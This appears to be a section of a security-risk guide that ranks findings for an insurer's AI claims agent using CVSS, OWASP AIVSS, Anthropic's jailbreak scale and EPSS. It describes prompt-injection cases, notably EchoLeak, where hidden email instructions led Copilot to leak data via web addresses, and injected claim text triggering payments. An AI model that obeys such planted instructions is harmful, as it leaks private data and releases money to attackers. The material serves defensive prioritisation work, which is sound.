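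The insurer has another reason not to adopt the content exclusion unchanged. A wrong answer to "Is this invoice genuine?" is a content issue in a chatbot, but in the claims agent it releases money. The team therefore needs to know what happens to the model's output before it dismisses a report as a content issue.

Anthropic's draft deals with a different danger, that of a model helping someone to attack others. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

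- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

Raters add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, raters assign it CJS-0 and stop scoring.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A CVSS base score would be the same in both cases. The CJS scale doesn't apply to F4, in which the attacker wants money from the insurer, not help with hacking. It would matter if the insurer offered the public a general-purpose model.

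### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at the security start-up Aim Security found and named, is a real-product example of Microsoft's highest severity class. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email and follow the instructions. It would then put information from its working context into a web address, and the employee's software would automatically request that address, sending the information to the attacker.

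The employee didn't have to click on anything. Anything Copilot could retrieve for that person was at risk, possibly including internal emails, documents and chat messages. Microsoft filtered for injected instructions and restricted outside links, but the researchers found ways past both.

Microsoft published the flaw in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711 and scored it 9.3 under CVSS 3.1. By then it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it knew of no customer harmed by an attack. The fix blocked this way of getting data out of Copilot but did not give the underlying model a reliable way to tell an email's contents from a user's instructions.

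EchoLeak and F4 both begin when the system reads a stranger's document as part of its normal work. Copilot was vulnerable because it could also access private data and send data out, while the insurer's agent can also make payments.

### Which model flaws should get a CVE

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's CVE number to its Copilot product, not to the language model inside it. Security specialists disagree about whether a model should ever get a CVE.

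The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, apply to the organisations that assign CVE numbers, many of which are software makers. These organisations may not decide whether to assign a number based solely on a product's use of AI. A flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, so an injection that only makes an assistant inaccurate would normally not qualify. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count either, which excludes many jailbreaks that get past a filter. If it is still unclear after an honest effort whether a flaw qualifies, the rules favour assigning a number.

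NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that responds to a hostile prompt is working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that exposed it. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. The CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, goes to the website's software because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA also argues that almost any model is open to extraction and hostile prompts, so a CVE for one model would give its users no information they could act on.

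The comparison with databases is weaker than it seems, because a database gives developers a dependable way to keep commands separate from data, and a developer who ignores it has made a mistake. The CWE entry on prompt injection describes models that often can't tell the two apart. According to the entry's guidance, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the root cause may be a different weakness when the instructions come from a third party's text, as in F4.

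One of the CVE Program's rules makes this disagreement a practical question of whether there is a secure way to use a model. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE if that functionality can be used securely. If it can't, a single CVE covers them all. NVIDIA in effect argues that developers can build safely around a model by controlling access and filtering its inputs and outputs. EchoLeak partly supports this, since Microsoft was able to close the leak without replacing the model. But there may be no fully secure design for an application that must both read strangers' text and act on it, in which case separate CVEs would obscure a weakness that such applications share.

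NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. The fault is in a specific file, and a CVE number would help users find and remove it. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, discussed a working group's draft guidance on AI products on 1 October 2025. The group took a view close to NVIDIA's, that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Board members wanted precise guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

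F4 will probably never get a CVE, whichever side wins. The insurer built the agent for its own use, and the rules advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. No other company has to install a fix or check whether it is affected. Any ranking method that starts from a CVE number will therefore skip F4.

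## Adjusting severity for what an agent can do

CVSS has no separate field for what an agent can do, so an analyst scoring F4, the prompt injection in uploaded claims, has to reflect the agent's powers in the impact metrics. OWASP's AIVSS scores those powers separately. It starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as whether it can act without human approval.

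OWASP has also given agents' powers more weight in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, moving "excessive agency" from sixth to third (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*). The OWASP AIVSS project announced version 0.8 of its scoring system on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), a review published by the security vendor Spektion, still listed 0.8 as the current version in July.

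### The ten factors

An assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the results. The last column scores the insurer's claims agent.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as databases or cloud controls | 1 |
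| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for searches and questions | Natural language drives tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation within strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
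| Persistence | No memory | Memory for one session | Memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited changes, such as one identity per tool | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed | Can update its own prompts or settings | Can alter tools, control flow or code | 0 |

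The factors add up to 5.5. Two of the scores depend on other findings in the insurer's list. Tools gets 1 partly because the role in F3 can read every database, and opacity gets 1 because of the disabled logs in F5. The 0.5 for non-determinism is lenient, since an assessor could argue that 12 successful injections in 100 tests show weak guardrails.

### From the factors to a score

The sum goes into two equations:

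AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is added to the CVSS score. The first bracket is the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and the factors determine how much of that gap to add. OWASP requires a CVSS 4.0 score, so a team with only a version 3.1 score must rescore the flaw first. The result is rounded to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

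OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw that scores 8.0. An attacker can use the flaw in a passive reporting tool to read a database. An autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. With the default multipliers, a factor sum of 5 is enough to raise the score from 8.0 to 9.0, which is critical.

| What is known about attacks | Threat multiplier |
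|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw | 1.00 |
| Working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists | 0.97 (default) |
| Nobody knows of an attack | 0.50 |

| Strength of the mitigation | Mitigation factor |
|---|---|
| None, or ineffective | 1.00 (default) |
| Partial: incomplete, unreliable or untested | 0.83 |
| Strong: tested and consistently enforced | 0.67 |

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier almost as high as the value for active attacks because it considers a demonstrated attack on an agent easy to turn into a real one. Many such attacks are written in plain language and need no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working exploit. The default mitigation factor does not reduce the score, because defences for agents are often incomplete, untested or easy to bypass. An assessor who wants a lower value has to show that the defence works.

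The threat multiplier applies only to the uplift. If F1, the flaw in the insurer's inference server, went from having no known attacks to having known attacks, its score would rise only from 9.5 to 9.7.

### Scoring the insurer's findings

With the default multipliers, F1's uplift is 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.4, which takes it from 9.3 to 9.7.

The uplift for F4 is larger if the analyst starts from a low score. In one of OWASP's examples, a prompt injection that makes an online assistant give inaccurate results has a CVSS score of 2.1. If the analyst scores F4 the same way and accounts for the agent's powers only through the factors, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 4.2, which raises F4 to 6.3. When the uplift is larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on patching the flaw.

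The insurer can do that by fixing F3 and F5. Limiting the role to the tables the agent needs would lower the tools factor to 0.5. Turning on the logs would lower the opacity factor to 0.5, because the logs would record what the agent did but not fully explain why. The factor sum would then fall to 4.5 and F4's score to 5.5. Both misconfigurations therefore raise F4's score, which the scanner's labels of "medium" and "low" don't reflect.

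However, OWASP's instructions don't support a score of 2.1 for F4. They require assessors to count harm to every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, and the insurer's agent can make payments. The starting score should therefore be at least 8.3, the score for false payments. Starting from 8.3 gives an AIVSS score of 9.2, and fixing F3 and F5 then lowers the AIVSS score by only 0.2. It also counts the tools twice, once in the CVSS impact metrics and again in the tools factor.

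| Finding | CVSS | AIVSS | AIVSS after fixing F3 and F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| F2, if only the claims model uses the data | 7.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| F4, scored as inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| F4, scored as false payments | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| F5, scored like OWASP's example of missing logs | 5.3 | 7.8 | Fixed |
| F6, with no agent in the account | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

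F1's score barely changes when F3 is repaired, even though the F3 role would let an intruder on the server read the databases. F1's CVSS score is so close to 10 that all ten factors together can add only 0.7. The score for F6, the notebook in an empty test account, is not raised because no agent runs there, but it is still slightly above the score for an injection that can pay out money.

F3 has no row because an over-broad role scores 0 by itself under CVSS. The formula would combine that 0 with the agent's factors to give 5.3, a medium rating for a weakness with no direct effect. Listing F5 separately counts the missing logs twice, since they have already raised the opacity factor in every other score.

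### What the formula does to a ranking

For findings in the same agent, with the same multipliers, the two equations reduce to a straight line. For the claims agent it is approximately:

AIVSS = 5.3 + 0.47 × CVSS

A higher CVSS score always produces a higher result on this line, apart from ties caused by rounding, so findings with the same factors, threat multiplier and mitigation factor cannot change order. A gap of one CVSS point shrinks to about half a point. Any flaw in the claims agent that scores 7.8 or more under CVSS becomes critical, any that scores 3.5 or more becomes at least high, and none can be low.

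OWASP says that amplification can "significantly reshuffle" findings and that teams should prioritise by the AIVSS order. Its ten worked examples involve different agents, so their order could change:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Exploitation of agent orchestration | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
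| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Unsafe interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Switching from CVSS to AIVSS changes the order of only one of the 45 possible pairs among the ten examples. Identity impersonation scores higher than cascading failures under CVSS and 0.1 lower under AIVSS. The number of critical ratings rises from three to seven, and the range of scores narrows from 2.1–9.4 to 7.1–10.0. Three of the examples are medium and one is low under CVSS, but all ten are high or critical under AIVSS.

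OWASP says the scores rank findings but don't measure the distance between them, so teams should compare severity bands, treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, and never average scores across findings. This advice is sound, but it leaves seven of the ten examples tied. The same limit applies to the CVSS score that the formula takes as input. That score reflects a position in an expert ranking, so subtracting it from 10 and multiplying the difference treats a rank as a measured quantity.

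A third-party tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, sorts findings instead of using arithmetic. It puts findings with an AIVSS risk first, then those where the assessor is unsure, then unevaluated ones, and orders each group by CVSS band. The resulting order doesn't imply how much more severe one finding is than another, but it can't distinguish an agent with one dangerous power from an agent with several.

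### Credit for mitigation

A strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67. The score can't exceed 10 before this adjustment, so a strongly mitigated finding scores at most 6.7, which is medium. A partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, so no partly mitigated finding can be critical. If a company sets deadlines only for high and critical findings, its assessors can exempt any flaw from a deadline by rating its mitigation as strong.

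OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor reduces the CVSS part of the score too, so the final score can fall below that floor. With a strong mitigation, F1 drops to 6.5 from its starting score of 9.3. Lower scores for well-defended flaws are still reasonable.

The limit of 0.67 reflects OWASP's judgement that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP describes the value as provisional and agreed among the designers, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

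A larger difficulty is deciding where to record a defence. Suppose the insurer requires a clerk to approve every payment, and F4 starts at 8.3. If the assessor records this by lowering autonomy from 1 to 0, F4 falls from 9.2 to 9.0. Recording it as a strong mitigation instead lowers F4 to 6.2. The clerk's approval also counts as user interaction in CVSS, and under the formula, an assessor can count it in all three places. Two careful teams could therefore put the same defended agent in different bands, so an organisation should write down its own rule before scoring.

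### Judging the factors

OWASP's examples don't always follow its scoring guide. The goal manipulation example scores self-modification as 1 because the attacker's messages gradually change the assistant's goals. The guide reserves 1 for agents that can alter tools, control flow or code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their own prompts or settings. Using 0.5 would lower the example's overall score from 7.1 to 6.7 and its rating from high to medium.

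*Beyond the Mandate*, the payments-protocol study, adds two rules to prevent such choices. Non-determinism counts only if a decision by the language model helps the attack succeed. Self-modification counts only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, tools, model settings or policy while running. Under the first rule, OWASP would have trouble justifying the full point it gives non-determinism in its missing-logs example, because an ordinary software defect causes that problem.

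Non-determinism also can't replace the success rate that CVSS leaves out. F4 gets 0.5 whether the injection works on 2% or 20% of attempts, as long as the assessor considers the guardrails strict.

AITBM, a competing framework, notes in its comparison with AIVSS that all ten AIVSS factors carry equal weight. Other factors can therefore outweigh an agent's tools. The assistant in OWASP's goal manipulation example has no relevant tools, but it has long-term memory and gets full points for context, non-determinism and self-modification, for a sum of 6.5. The insurer's claims agent can pay out money and read every database, yet its sum is 5.5. If both start from a CVSS score of 2.1, the assistant ends at 7.1 and the claims agent at 6.3. A team that cares most about irreversible actions should look at autonomy and tools separately as well as at the sum.

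Contributors surveyed by OWASP in December 2025 ranked the risks differently from OWASP's own list in version 0.8. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation is last on OWASP's list and has the lowest score among the examples, partly because OWASP chose a scenario in which the assistant can do little harm. The contributors' average scores covered only 31% of the available range, so they saw no great gap between the ten risks. OWASP takes this as support for a score with many factors, but it is not evidence that these ten factors, equally weighted, put findings in the right order.

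### Version 0.5 and the payments protocol

The previous published version, 0.5, used a plain average:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP chose the average because it considered the flaw and the agent equally important and wanted a formula users could easily follow. The equation had no mitigation factor, and the suggested threat multiplier for a flaw with no known attack was 0.91 rather than 0.50. The factor list included goal-driven planning instead of the natural language factor in version 0.8. OWASP also planned to let customers replace the base score with one adjusted for their environment, whereas the 0.8 equation uses the base score.

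Averaging could lower the score of a serious flaw. Lakera, a security vendor that contributed to AIVSS, argued for the method because a flaw that looks moderate can become catastrophic once an agent acts on it. But under the formula Lakera described, a factor sum of 5.5 would have cut F1 from 9.3 to 7.2. Version 0.8 fixes this because, without mitigation credit, the agent's features can only raise a score.

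*Beyond the Mandate* applied version 0.5 to 48 threats against the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. Eight reached the high band. In one, an attacker plants text in a product catalogue so that the agent prepares a payment authorisation the user never intended. This threat had a CVSS score of 8.3, the same as for false payments in F4, and a factor sum of 6.5, giving a result of 7.2.

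Another threat in the study, the reuse of a valid payment authorisation, scored 8.9 under CVSS but 6.3 under AIVSS when a single agent reused it. When several agents could use the authorisation at once, the multi-agent factor rose from 0 to 1, raising the AIVSS score to 6.7.

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted catalogue text | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
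| Reused authorisation, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Reused authorisation, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

The last column keeps the same factor sums and assumes no mitigation, although a full reassessment would have to replace the planning factor with one for natural language. The reused authorisation moves from medium to critical even though the threat is unchanged. Organisations should therefore record the version next to each score and not compare scores across versions.

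The study demonstrates attacks for the eight high-rated threats, which is good evidence that those threats are real. But without similar attempts on the other 40, it can't show that the formula separated the dangerous threats from the rest. Its raters agreed closely, but that agreement may not hold for version 0.8, which has a different formula and one different factor.

### Criticism from outside

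Westcott chose not to use AIVSS at Spektion. He argues that most organisations lack the detailed system knowledge and agent expertise it requires. An AI product's developers may have that knowledge, but the AIVSS factors depend on how each customer deploys the product. Spektion sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it has an interest in promoting that alternative, but OWASP's own list of prerequisites supports his point about expertise.

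The AIVSS formula needs only a CVSS 4.0 score, so Westcott is wrong to say that it depends on a published CVE. OWASP invented the scenarios in its examples and scored them directly. The insurer can score F4 the same way if someone on its team can work out the CVSS score.

His other objection is to the workload. OWASP asks for a new assessment whenever a change may affect the system's risk. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between 1 January and mid-July 2026, compared with 115 of the Chrome browser. If 3% of the Codex releases mattered, a figure assumed for the sake of argument, a customer would have to rescore each flaw more than 15 times in about six months. But several of the insurer's factors depend on its own role permissions, logs and approval rules, which a supplier's release wouldn't normally change. A company could watch those settings and rescore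 when one changes, though new tools or a new model would still require a new assessment.

AITBM adds that AIVSS can't record how confident an assessor is and doesn't monitor whether an agent's behaviour drifts. AITBM offers both features, so its comparison favours its own design. The point about confidence is still fair, because the sum doesn't show whether a factor was scored from a test or a guess.

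Another option is to keep the two scores separate. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of add-on skills for AI agents, reports its agentic score beside the CVSS score instead of combining them. Its data exposure and supply chain cases score 1.84 and 2.30 under CVSS, both low, yet receive a "suspicious" verdict because of instructions that could leak data or bring in outside code as the agent runs. A language model gives these verdicts, so they aren't independent proof of danger. Separate scores would still help the insurer's team see that F1 is a severe flaw in a server and that F4 is dangerous because of what the agent may do.

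## Estimating the chance of attack

CVSS and AIVSS both let an assessor record whether attackers already use a flaw, but neither estimates the chance that they will start. The team can look up such an estimate for F1, the flaw in the insurer's inference server, because public sources track attacks by CVE number. The team must rely on weaker evidence for the other findings.

### Catalogues of exploited flaws

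The best-known record of past attacks is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations* gives the conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a patch or workaround. Failed attempts count as evidence. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a paper from NIST and CISA, gives the further condition that the flaw must matter to the US government or to critical infrastructure. Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, usually within two weeks.

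If a flaw is in CISA's catalogue, a team can be confident that someone has tried to exploit it. A flaw's absence is much weaker evidence that nobody has. The catalogue held 1,228 flaws in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs at the time, and private lists are often longer. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) compares CISA's listing dates with VulnCheck's for exploited flaws in Langflow, a tool for building agents. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had listed twelve such flaws. CISA had listed only six of these, two of them four to five months after VulnCheck.

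### EPSS

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every published CVE a probability that sensors will observe at least one attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, which publishes CVSS, hosts the working group that develops EPSS.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains how the developers calculate the scores. They collect dated facts about each flaw, such as its type, the maker of the product, whether attack code is public and whether CISA has listed it. Decoy servers, network sensors and software on individual machines provide dated records of attempted attacks. A machine-learning model then learns which facts tend to precede attacks. To test the model, the developers train it on twelve months of old data and compare its predictions with the attacks recorded in the following two months.

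A recent attack on a flaw doesn't directly raise its EPSS score. The developers use attack records in training but leave them out of the daily predictions. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Commercial partners sell the attack data, so scores that revealed it would make it less valuable. The model would also learn to give very low scores to any flaw without observed attacks, although sensors miss many attacks. FIRST therefore advises letting evidence of exploitation override the EPSS score. A team should check the exploited-flaw lists first and use EPSS for flaws not on them.

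The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports that version 5 got 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would get 1.0 and a random guess about 0.025.

A new version of the scoring model can change a flaw's score overnight. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on release day, most likely because of the new model rather than any new threat. A team that fixes everything above a set score should check after each release how many findings now exceed it.

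CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, has criticised EPSS because even members of FIRST's working group can't see important details of the model. It also warned that the donated data and labour behind the scores could stop. Empirical Security has since promised long-term support, which eases that worry but leaves EPSS dependent on one company.

### Coverage and efficiency

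Three percentages describe how well a rule for choosing which flaws to fix performs. Effort is the share of all flaws the rule selects. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws it selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose attackers exploit 30 out of 1,000 flaws, and the rule selects 100, including 20 of the 30. Its effort is 10%, its coverage 67% and its efficiency 20%.

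| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher, October 2023 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 10% or higher, October 2023 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CVSS 7 or higher, March 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS, with the threshold set for similar coverage, March 2025 | 6% | Roughly 75% | 47% |

The 2023 figures come from FIRST, and the 2025 figures, the latest published, come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. In 2025, EPSS flagged about as many exploited vulnerabilities as the CVSS rule with roughly an eighth of the work. FIRST cites research showing that most organisations fix 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities each month, so few could keep up with a rule that selects half of all vulnerabilities.

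The developers of EPSS made both comparisons, using attacks that their own data partners observed. If those partners' sensors miss an attack, the flaw counts as unexploited. The figures also cover the worldwide catalogue, of which AI software is a small part, so they don't show how well EPSS works on inference servers. Better efficiency can also mean lower coverage. The 10% threshold in 2023 left out more than a third of the flaws that attackers later tried to exploit.

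### How small chances add up

Findings that a team might dismiss individually can together pose a substantial risk. If a hundred independent findings each have a 1% chance of exploitation, the chance that at least one is exploited is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. FIRST notes that teams can combine EPSS scores in this way for a laptop or a whole office, but can't do so with CVSS scores.

Flaws are often not exploited independently. If one attack tool covered all hundred flaws and its owner would exploit either all of them or none, the chance of at least one exploitation would stay at 1%. Forty servers with the same faulty library also share one EPSS score, and a team shouldn't count that score forty times as if it described separate flaws.

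An EPSS score estimates the chance of an attempted attack anywhere the sensors can detect, not of a successful attack on one company. If a hundred flaws each have a score of 1%, there is a 63% chance that someone, somewhere, will try to exploit at least one of them within 30 days. For a single flaw, a 1% chance in each 30-day window becomes about 11% over twelve windows, if the score stays the same and the windows are independent.

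Mell and Spring use this arithmetic to look backwards. Their Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) estimate is the probability that sensors have observed an attack on a flaw at some time since its first EPSS score. It combines the scores from the start of each 30-day window:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is scaled down in proportion to the window's length. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16 in any window, but its LEV was 0.70 after 20 windows.

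Mell and Spring propose ranking flaws by the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV, and 1 if the flaw is on a list of exploited flaws. The result is useful for sorting but isn't a forecast, because LEV covers the past and EPSS covers the next 30 days.

Nobody knows LEV's margin of error, because the attack data needed to test it isn't public. Mell and Spring call the estimate a lower bound because past attacks make later ones more likely. But FIRST says that EPSS scores assume no knowledge of whether attacks have happened, which is different from assuming that none have. If past attacks raise the chance of another, their absence must lower it, so the chance of a first attack in a given month would be below the published score. Combining 20 such scores would then overstate the overall chance of attack.

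LEV can't replace a list of confirmed attacks either. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 included no more than 60% of CISA's catalogue.

### Two attacks on Langflow

Langflow's CVE-2025-3248 lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. The table compares it with CVE-2026-33017, a similar flaw in the same product a year later.

| Event | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
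|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 7 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
| Public attack code | 9 April | None when attacks began |
| First attempt on a decoy server | 10 April | 18 March |
| VulnCheck listing | 12 April | 19 March |
| CISA listing | 5 May | 25 March |

The first attempts to exploit a vulnerability in Langflow came three days after its disclosure in 2025. In *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, Ullrich (2025) saw requests that tried to read a system file to check whether the server was vulnerable. Attackers could have started earlier, because Langflow had released the fix about two weeks before Ullrich wrote on 12 April. The release notes mentioned a change to user checks but not that it fixed a serious vulnerability.

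Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a critical Langflow bug 20 hours after the advisory was published. SC Media reports that several addresses sent identical requests to Sysdig's decoys within minutes of one another. The attackers had only the advisory to work from, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. A team that waited for public attack code before treating the bug as urgent would have responded after the attacks had begun.

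OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) records that CISA's assessment gave the older flaw's exploitation status as "none" until 5 May, more than three weeks after VulnCheck listed it. SecAlerts' *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives an EPSS score of 79.4% and already marks the flaw as exploited. The score was 93% in mid-July 2025, and thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability* gives almost the same figure for 8 June 2026. Under EPSS version 5, it reached nearly 100%. All these scores date from after the attacks began, so they can't show whether EPSS would have warned a team in time.

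Attackers don't always move quickly. One of the twelve Langflow flaws has a CVE number from 2024, but VulnCheck didn't list it as exploited until August 2026.

### How AI has changed the time available

Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, according to VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*. That figure covers only flaws CISA lists, and it would also fall if CISA processed its evidence faster. It shows that defenders have less time before a listing, but not how much of the change is due to AI.

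AI can do the work that used to delay attackers. TrendAI (2026), a security vendor, reports that its research system scored 97% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 confirmed flaws in open-source projects. For each success, the system had to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. Turning a crash into a working break-in usually takes more work. The 20-hour Langflow attack needed only one web request, so a skilled person could have written it without AI.

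Defenders may also wait longer for public analysis of a new flaw. NIST's April 2026 criteria for the National Vulnerability Database prioritise flaws that CISA lists as exploited and flaws in federal government software or software classed as critical, according to SC Media's *NIST overhauls National Vulnerability Database operations amidst record CVE growth*. NIST also moved its backlog of entries from before 1 March into the "Not Scheduled" category. If an inference server is in neither software group, NIST may not analyse a flaw in it until attackers have exploited the flaw and CISA has listed it, unless someone requests analysis sooner.

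EPSS is less exposed to this change because, since version 4, it has used details from the CVE records themselves when the database has none. Its predictions may still be less accurate when those records contain less detail.

### Evidence for findings without a CVE

Misconfigurations, custom agents and most flaws in model behaviour have no CVE number, so they have no EPSS score, no LEV and no place in CISA's catalogue. A zero in the spreadsheet columns for these measures means "not assessed" rather than "safe". Four other kinds of evidence can help estimate the chance of attack.

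Decoy servers show whether attackers look for a weakness and what they do with it. Reiter and colleagues' company put vulnerable copies of Langflow on the internet. An attacker had an interactive session on one eight days after it went up, and later ran a tool that collected credentials. TrendAI ran Langflow decoys from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 requests to the function that CVE-2025-3248 affects.

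Request counts exaggerate the number of attackers. The requests in TrendAI's data came from 70 addresses, and three of those sent about half of them. Three different CVEs also produce identical requests to the same Langflow function, so sensor data can show that someone is attacking Langflow but not which flaw they are using. That ambiguity matters less when estimating the danger to a product than when scoring a single CVE.

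**Incident data** may be more relevant because it comes from the organisation itself. The insurer knows how often its customers submit forged invoices and how often someone steals an employee's login. The fraud figure shows how many customers have a motive to try prompt injection or data poisoning, and the theft figure shows how often an intruder gets as far as the cloud account, though neither measures the attacks themselves.

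**Internet exposure** shows whether strangers can reach the weakness. Kovacs reported in June 2025 that more than 1,600 Langflow servers were open to the internet and that over 370 IP addresses had tried to exploit CVE-2025-3248 in a month. It was unclear how many of the servers were vulnerable, so these counts don't give an attack rate. A team can assess whether its own systems are vulnerable and reachable by checking the software version and testing the connection from outside.

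**Attacker effort** covers the access, skill and time an attack requires, compared with what the attacker gains. An attack that needs a stolen identity and takes months will attract fewer people than one that needs a customer account and a paragraph of text. Teams should revise their estimates of effort often, because AI keeps reducing the skill and time required.

### One-year chances for the insurer

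The chances below are invented for the example. Each is the probability that someone successfully uses the weakness against the insurer within a year.

| Finding | Invented one-year chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| F1, flaw in the inference server | 5% | Outsiders cannot reach the server directly |
| F2, writable training data | 3% | Requires an identity in the cloud account and an unusual motive |
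| F4, prompt injection in claims | 30% | Any customer can try, and success pays money |
| F6, open notebook server | 60% | Anyone on the internet can find and use it |

For F1, suppose the team estimates a 10% chance that an intruder gets into the internal network this year and a 50% chance that such an intruder finds and uses the flaw. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of attack. A high EPSS score would justify raising the 50% but not the 10%, because EPSS doesn't account for a customer's firewall. The 5% estimate would be far too low if an attacker could trigger the flaw through an uploaded file that the agent passes to the server.

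The estimate for F2 could start from the same 10%, here as the chance of an intrusion using a stolen cloud identity. If three in ten such intruders tampered with the training data, the chance of attack would be 3%. Most would probably prefer to make money sooner by stealing credentials or mining cryptocurrency, as the intruders on the Langflow decoys did. A disgruntled employee who already has an identity would need a separate estimate.

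For F4, most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will make a serious attempt. If each try has a 12% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If the team puts the chance of a persistent attacker at 40%, the overall chance of a successful attack is about 29%, which the team can round to 30%. Records of past claims fraud could support the 40% estimate, and a limit on repeated claims would lower the 72%.

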